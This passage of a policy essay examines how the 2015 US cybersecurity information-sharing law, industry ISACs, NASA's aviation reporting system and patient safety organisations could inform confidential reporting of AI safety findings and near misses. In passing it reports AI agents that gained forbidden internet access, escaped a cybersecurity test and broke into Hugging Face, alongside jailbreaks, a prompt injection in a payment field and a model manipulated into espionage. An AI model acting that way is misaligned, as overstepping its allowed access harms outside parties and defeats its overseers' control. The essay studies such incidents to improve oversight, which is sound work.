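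It is also unclear how much credit the Act deserves for the service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Implementation of CISA 2015* that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act, and that the Act led to automated tools. But the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that Homeland Security was already working on the automated service under other legal powers.

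These figures exclude the warnings that companies send one another directly, which the Act also protects. Those warnings may be the Act's main benefit, but nobody measures it. The figures do show that legal protection alone won't keep a sharing system going. An AI equivalent would also need staff to recruit members and check reports, and enough regular contributors to keep running if the largest one left.

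### Sector centres and the proposed AI centre

Companies also share through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. The first ones followed a 1998 directive from President Clinton that encouraged the private sector to create them. A member that notices an attack reports it to its centre, whose analysts can check the report, remove the member's name and warn the other members. Many centres mark each message with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared. Red restricts it to the named recipients, and green lets them share it within their community. The Act requires recipients to respect such limits if they are lawful.

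An ISAC would suit the case of the forty-one banks with the same faulty payment tool. A bank that found the fault itself could alert the others through the financial centre, FS-ISAC, within hours and without giving its name. But a bank that hadn't joined might never hear of the fault. Membership fees can be a barrier for small organisations, and the centres can't always count on public money. In 2025 the federal government stopped funding the centre for state and local governments, and the centre then began to charge its members.

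The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical industries. Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the White House's national cyber director. Organising a centre around a technology makes sense, because hospitals, banks and power companies may all use the same model. The plan also promised more cyber risk evaluations and guidance for companies, according to PubKGroup's *Trump AI Plan Calls for Cybersecurity Assessments, Threat Info-Sharing*.

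The plan set no date for opening the centre, and later reports suggest that the gap it would fill remained. In March 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) was still arguing for bringing AI companies into robust sharing arrangements. In November, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that several experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge for people using AI to defend computer systems. It listed better sharing of threat information as an option for policymakers. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

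A new centre could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of what companies may send it. But it couldn't grant immunity, so members would depend on the 2015 Act and its definitions.

### Which AI findings the Act covers

Congress wrote those definitions for attacks on computers, and they don't mention AI. The table estimates how they would apply to four safety findings.

| Finding | Does the Act protect sharing it? | Reason |
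|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential | Yes | It gives someone unauthorised access to a computer system |
| A jailbreak | Sometimes | It depends on what the safeguard was protecting |
| A dangerous-capability result | Usually not | It describes what a model can do, not an attack or a weakness in a system |
| The dangerous dose | Almost certainly not | Nobody has attacked anything |

Suppose a thief steals the key that an evaluator uses to access a developer's unreleased model. The evaluator can tell the developer, other evaluators and the government which key was stolen, how the thief took it and what the thief did with it. The Act expressly covers this information because it describes a method of unauthorised access and the resulting harm. The evaluator should leave out the key itself, because recipients don't need it to recognise the attack. The Act would probably also have covered OpenAI's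 warning to Hugging Face about its agents' break-in, though it gives no immunity for the break-in itself.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the definition of a security vulnerability depends on the definition of a security control. A vulnerability is something that could help a person defeat a security control, and a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A prompt that makes a clinic's AI assistant reveal other patients' records defeats such a control, and so does text in a payment's reference field that makes a bank's AI tool approve a fraud. But a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb defeats a safeguard meant to protect people, and the computer system works as well as before. A developer could argue that the prompt damages the system's "integrity" by making it disobey its operator, but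 a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on that argument.

The antitrust exemption is also a difficulty because it applies only when companies are dealing with a "cybersecurity threat", which excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A person who persuades a chatbot to break its rules may have done only that. Two developers could therefore exchange a prompt that counts as an indicator and still fall outside the exemption. Ordinary antitrust law would probably allow the exchange anyway, but the companies would be relying on the same uncertain law that the Act was meant to clarify.

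Whether the Act covers distillation is uncertain for similar reasons. A rival that opens thousands of accounts under false names may be gaining unauthorised access or only breaking the terms of service. Developers would want to compare account details, which could look like the customer lists that the exemption doesn't cover. Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI" but that Congress should add terms for things like distillation attacks. Just Security holds that the Act doesn't cover the current set of AI risks. Daniel's view fits the text better for attacks on AI systems, but Just Security is right that the Act doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

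A dangerous-capability result might show that a model can plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Such a finding could be extremely important to other developers, but it doesn't identify an attack or a vulnerable system. That changes when someone uses the capability. CNAS recounts that in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign. Details of the group's methods would be indicators, but a test result that predicted such a campaign a month earlier probably wouldn't have been. If the model found a specific flaw in a hospital's software during the test, the developer could share that flaw under the Act, but not its general conclusion about how capable the model was.

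The dangerous dose doesn't meet any part of the definition. The nurse has permission to use the assistant, the half-finished note isn't an attack, and the filter that missed the dose was there to protect patients, not the computer. If a criminal had altered the assistant's data to make it recommend overdoses, the Act would cover a warning about the tampering, even though the wrong answer and the danger to the child would be the same.

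Congress could widen the definitions to include accidents, but it should be careful about extending all the Act's protections to them. A company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, so it makes sense to stop regulators from using the report against it. A developer that reports a dangerous dose given by its model is reporting a fault in its own product. Under the same rule, a medical regulator that learned of the fault from this report might be unable to use it to order the product's withdrawal. Protection from antitrust claims carries much less risk, because telling a rival about a wrong dose doesn't help either company avoid responsibility for its own patients.

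## Protected reporting in aviation and health care

The 2015 Act mostly protects warnings about attacks on computers. People in aviation and health care have spent decades trying to learn from ordinary mistakes, including ones that hurt nobody, so their reporting systems are a closer model for a case like the dangerous dose.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

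The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so it asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

### How a report travels

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

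1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else who notices a hazard sends NASA a form. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA refers it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
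3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA takes out the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report.
6. Reports that analysts select for further study go into a public database, with the reporter's own account of what happened.

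The returned strip is a receipt, and it can save a pilot's licence. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against anyone, but it may learn of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. If that happens, the FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified
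- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Excluding accidents and crimes is sensible. An accident may have victims who deserve an explanation, and the NTSB needs to know whom to interview. If crimes were not excluded, a smuggler could use the form to keep evidence from prosecutors.

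According to the FAA, confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. People also report for reasons other than penalty relief. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, noted in 2018 that about 42% of reports did not involve broken rules.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total. Most pilots no longer need to fill in a separate form. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 85% of them from their own reporting systems. Processing the reports costs roughly $3 million a year, about a quarter of what CISA spends on its automated exchange of cyber threat indicators.

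One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, so a crew could follow its chart and still surprise the controller. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy, told the regional control centre and promised corrected charts. NASA can't order such corrections. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

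### What voluntary reports cannot measure

NASA doesn't verify the reports in its ASRS database, and many people who see a hazard never report it. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

Data from before the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people, show how large the gap between reported and actual close calls can be. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, compared aircraft tracking data with pilots' reports to the Aviation Safety Action Program, a separate voluntary system. Pilots had filed about 18 reports a year on close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The tracking data showed that helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically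 of each other about 390 times a month.

Many of those encounters were probably routine, because pilots there often relied on seeing and avoiding one another. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) also gives a stricter count of how often helicopters and aeroplanes came within 500 feet of each other. This happened 5.6 times a month, still nearly four times the rate of reports.

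The reports described the right dangers, including helicopters flying too high and one controller doing two jobs. But helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event, and publish a database of close encounters based on objective measurements.

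AI developers already have something like the tracking data, because they can keep records of what their models do. Anthropic found its three intrusions through such records rather than through a report. A report can reveal that a kind of failure exists, and a search of the records can then show how common it is.

### Patient safety organisations

Hospitals had a similar problem with medical errors, and a greater fear of lawsuits. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets a hospital or clinic send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation. This outside body must be listed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and can't be an insurer or regulator. It analyses reports from several health care providers and advises them on preventing harm.

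The Act protects "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code, this includes data and analysis that a provider assembles for a patient safety organisation and sends to it, if the material could improve care. It also includes the organisation's own analysis. A patient who sues can't obtain this material or use it as evidence, and nobody can get it through a public records request. Sharing a document can easily forfeit ordinary legal privilege, but this privilege generally survives disclosures the Act permits.

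The Act also requires work product to be kept secret, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product that identifies a provider, patient or reporter can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the U.S. Code. Among other exceptions, a provider may tell the Food and Drug Administration about a product the agency regulates. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

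Medical records, bills and other original records are never work product, even if the hospital sends copies to its patient safety organisation. The same is true of anything the hospital keeps separately from its patient safety system.

Suppose a nurse crosses out a dangerous dose that the clinic's AI assistant suggested for a child. The entry in the child's medical record isn't privileged, but the clinic's analysis of why staff had trusted the assistant would be if the clinic wrote it for its patient safety organisation and sent it there. If the clinic also wants to warn the maker of the assistant, it should record the assistant's answer in a separate note, which the Act doesn't restrict. The maker and the model's developer couldn't use the Act to protect their own reports, because it covers licensed health care providers, though HHS could add other organisations by regulation.

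### Disputes over what hospitals may withhold

Many states also require hospitals to keep records of serious incidents. Injured patients have asked for those records, and some hospitals have replied that the records are privileged because they are part of the patient safety system.

Kentucky's Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a case about a patient who died after surgery. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thro, Butler and colleagues (2015) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that Congress had made this information privileged "regardless of contrary state law". In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury. The court held that records required by state law weren't work product, and that Florida's constitution gave patients a right to see them. Southern Baptist Hospital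 of Florida (2017) objected that a state could not override a federal definition. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

The hospitals were reasonably concerned that they would write less if a state could make any analysis an open record by requiring them to write it, and that a hospital group working in several states couldn't share such analyses safely. But under the Act's final rule, the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the protections don't exempt hospitals from other laws on information that isn't privileged. A family should be able to find out what happened to its child, even if the hospital's later discussion of the causes stays private.

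HHS took a similar position in 2016, when it advised that records a hospital keeps to meet an outside legal obligation are not work product. In a 2024 case involving the Florida health system BayCare, a federal appeals court broadened the privilege somewhat by holding that a document can qualify even if the hospital had other reasons for writing it. A hospital may therefore still need a lawyer to determine whether a particular report is privileged.

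### Uptake and results

More than half of American acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, concluded that the programme had fallen short at the national level. Patient safety organisations may send reports, with identifying details removed, to a national database, but only three did so in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one patient safety organisation told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

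Some of the reasons are technical. The database accepts only one format, and about half of the organisations that work with hospitals don't use it. The organisations also define harm in different ways. Hospitals also doubt that the privilege will hold up in court, or fear that HHS will punish them for what they report.

About 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered harm in 2008, and 25% did in 2018. Harm might have increased without the protected reporting programme, so these figures don't prove that it failed. But hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm events, so hospitals couldn't report them.

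Experts at one patient advocacy group told the inspector general that hospitals may be sending reports to patient safety organisations to hide the facts from families. The inspector general did not verify this. Most of the patient safety organisations it interviewed don't accept reports from patients, who may be the first to know that something went wrong. By March 2026 the agency in charge had carried out two of the inspector general's four recommendations, on involving patients and on explaining how it protects the data, according to HHS OIG. The other two, on coordination and technology, remained open.

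### Five design choices

| Choice | Aviation | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which can't punish pilots | A patient safety organisation that the hospital chooses |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the names of everyone involved | The organisation knows which hospital reported, but the national database doesn't |
| Protection | The FAA can't use the report and waives some penalties | Courts can't order disclosure, and employers can't retaliate |
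| What is excluded | Accidents and crimes, with no penalty relief for deliberate violations | Medical and other original records, and in some cases evidence of a crime |
| Who sees the lessons | Anyone, through the database, a newsletter and studies | Mainly hospitals that use the same organisation |

Aviation's reporting system is better at spreading warnings, because a lesson from one airline reaches pilots at all the others. The health care reporting system can examine events in which patients were hurt, whereas ASRS leaves harmful events to accident investigators. The systems differ partly because one federal agency regulates American pilots, so its promise not to punish them gives them strong protection. Hospitals have to worry about state regulators, federal insurers and patients' lawyers, and no single agency can make that promise on behalf of them all.

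### What carries over to AI

An AI company's position is more like a hospital's than an airline's. The FAA can offer pilots relief from penalties because it licenses them, but nobody licenses AI engineers. An engineer who wants to report a near miss is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking an NDA. A ban on retaliation like the one in the Patient Safety Act would therefore help more than a waiver of fines. The company would mainly want to keep the report out of lawsuits.

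Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, whereas only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If a report described agents that escaped a cybersecurity test and left one another messages on an improvised board, readers might work out that it came from OpenAI even if the company's name were missing. Removing the model's name would also make the warning much less useful to a clinic that needs to know whether its own product is affected.

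NASA removed the make and model of aircraft from its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database until 1995 and has included them since. A reporting system for AI could likewise withhold the engineer's name and publish the name of the model. This would give engineers at a large developer some protection, because many people could have written the report, but a report from a team of four would need vaguer details. Naming the model would also identify the developer, which would then need another reason to encourage reports, such as a promise that courts won't treat them as admissions of fault.

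A flaw in one model can reach thousands of products within a day, so an AI reporting system would also have to send alerts faster and more widely than ASRS does. NASA can often solve a problem by telling one airport or chart office. An alert about the dangerous dose would have to go to the developer, every company that builds medical products on the model, and then their clinics. The organisation receiving reports would need customer lists from developers and cloud hosts, which neither the aviation nor the patient safety system requires.

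CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, is probably the closest equivalent to NASA, because it understands the technology and can't fine developers. But it relies on their cooperation for access to unreleased models, so it might hesitate to issue an alert that embarrassed one of them. NASA also relies on airlines to forward most reports, but any pilot can bypass the airline and write to NASA directly. AI engineers, evaluators and clinics would need a similar right to report directly to CAISI.

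### Proposals for AI near misses

Researchers and senators have made related proposals. In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged the government to help companies share information about accidents and near misses. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and reports from the public. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 bill from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have created a database of voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, but Congress didn't pass it.

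Events in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of what such a system might have done. An OpenAI team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access about six or seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, almost the same interval as between United's near miss and the TWA crash. If an engineer had filed a confidential report in late May, an alert could have prompted Anthropic to search its records two months sooner. But an analyst would have had to spot a danger from one short account when OpenAI's responders had missed it.

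Critics can cite the health care disputes to argue that developers would use protected reporting to bury evidence. Lawmakers could largely prevent this by protecting only the report and any analysis written for it. The model's original records and the evaluator's test results would stay available to courts and regulators, and events that injured someone would go through mandatory incident reporting. Developers might want more protection than this, but an engineer could still speculate about a cause without worrying that a lawyer would read the guess to a jury.

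A collection of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves, as the FLARE-AI study warned. NASA protects reporters by destroying their original reports, but that wouldn't solve this problem, because a working jailbreak is dangerous whether or not anyone knows who found it. The receiving organisation could ask for a description first and collect the working prompt only if it needed to reproduce the flaw. For flaws that involve weapons, it could leave the prompt with the developer.

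The volume of reports may be the main practical difficulty. ASRS analysts screen about 126,000 reports a year, mostly from trained professionals. More than a billion people use AI, and if one in a thousand complained about a wrong answer each year, a similar system for AI would receive more than a million reports. Such a system could sensibly start with developers' staff, evaluators and professional users such as nurses, and let companies forward reports from their internal systems as airlines do.

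None of this would help the evaluator who found the dangerous dose unless the law also dealt with the NDA. The Patient Safety Act leaves in place contracts that require greater confidentiality, and the 2015 cybersecurity law also preserves NDAs. A law on AI near misses should bar enforcement of any contract term that stops someone from sending a safety finding in confidence to the receiving organisation. The developer would still be protected against publication and disclosure to rivals, and the evaluator could report the dose immediately.
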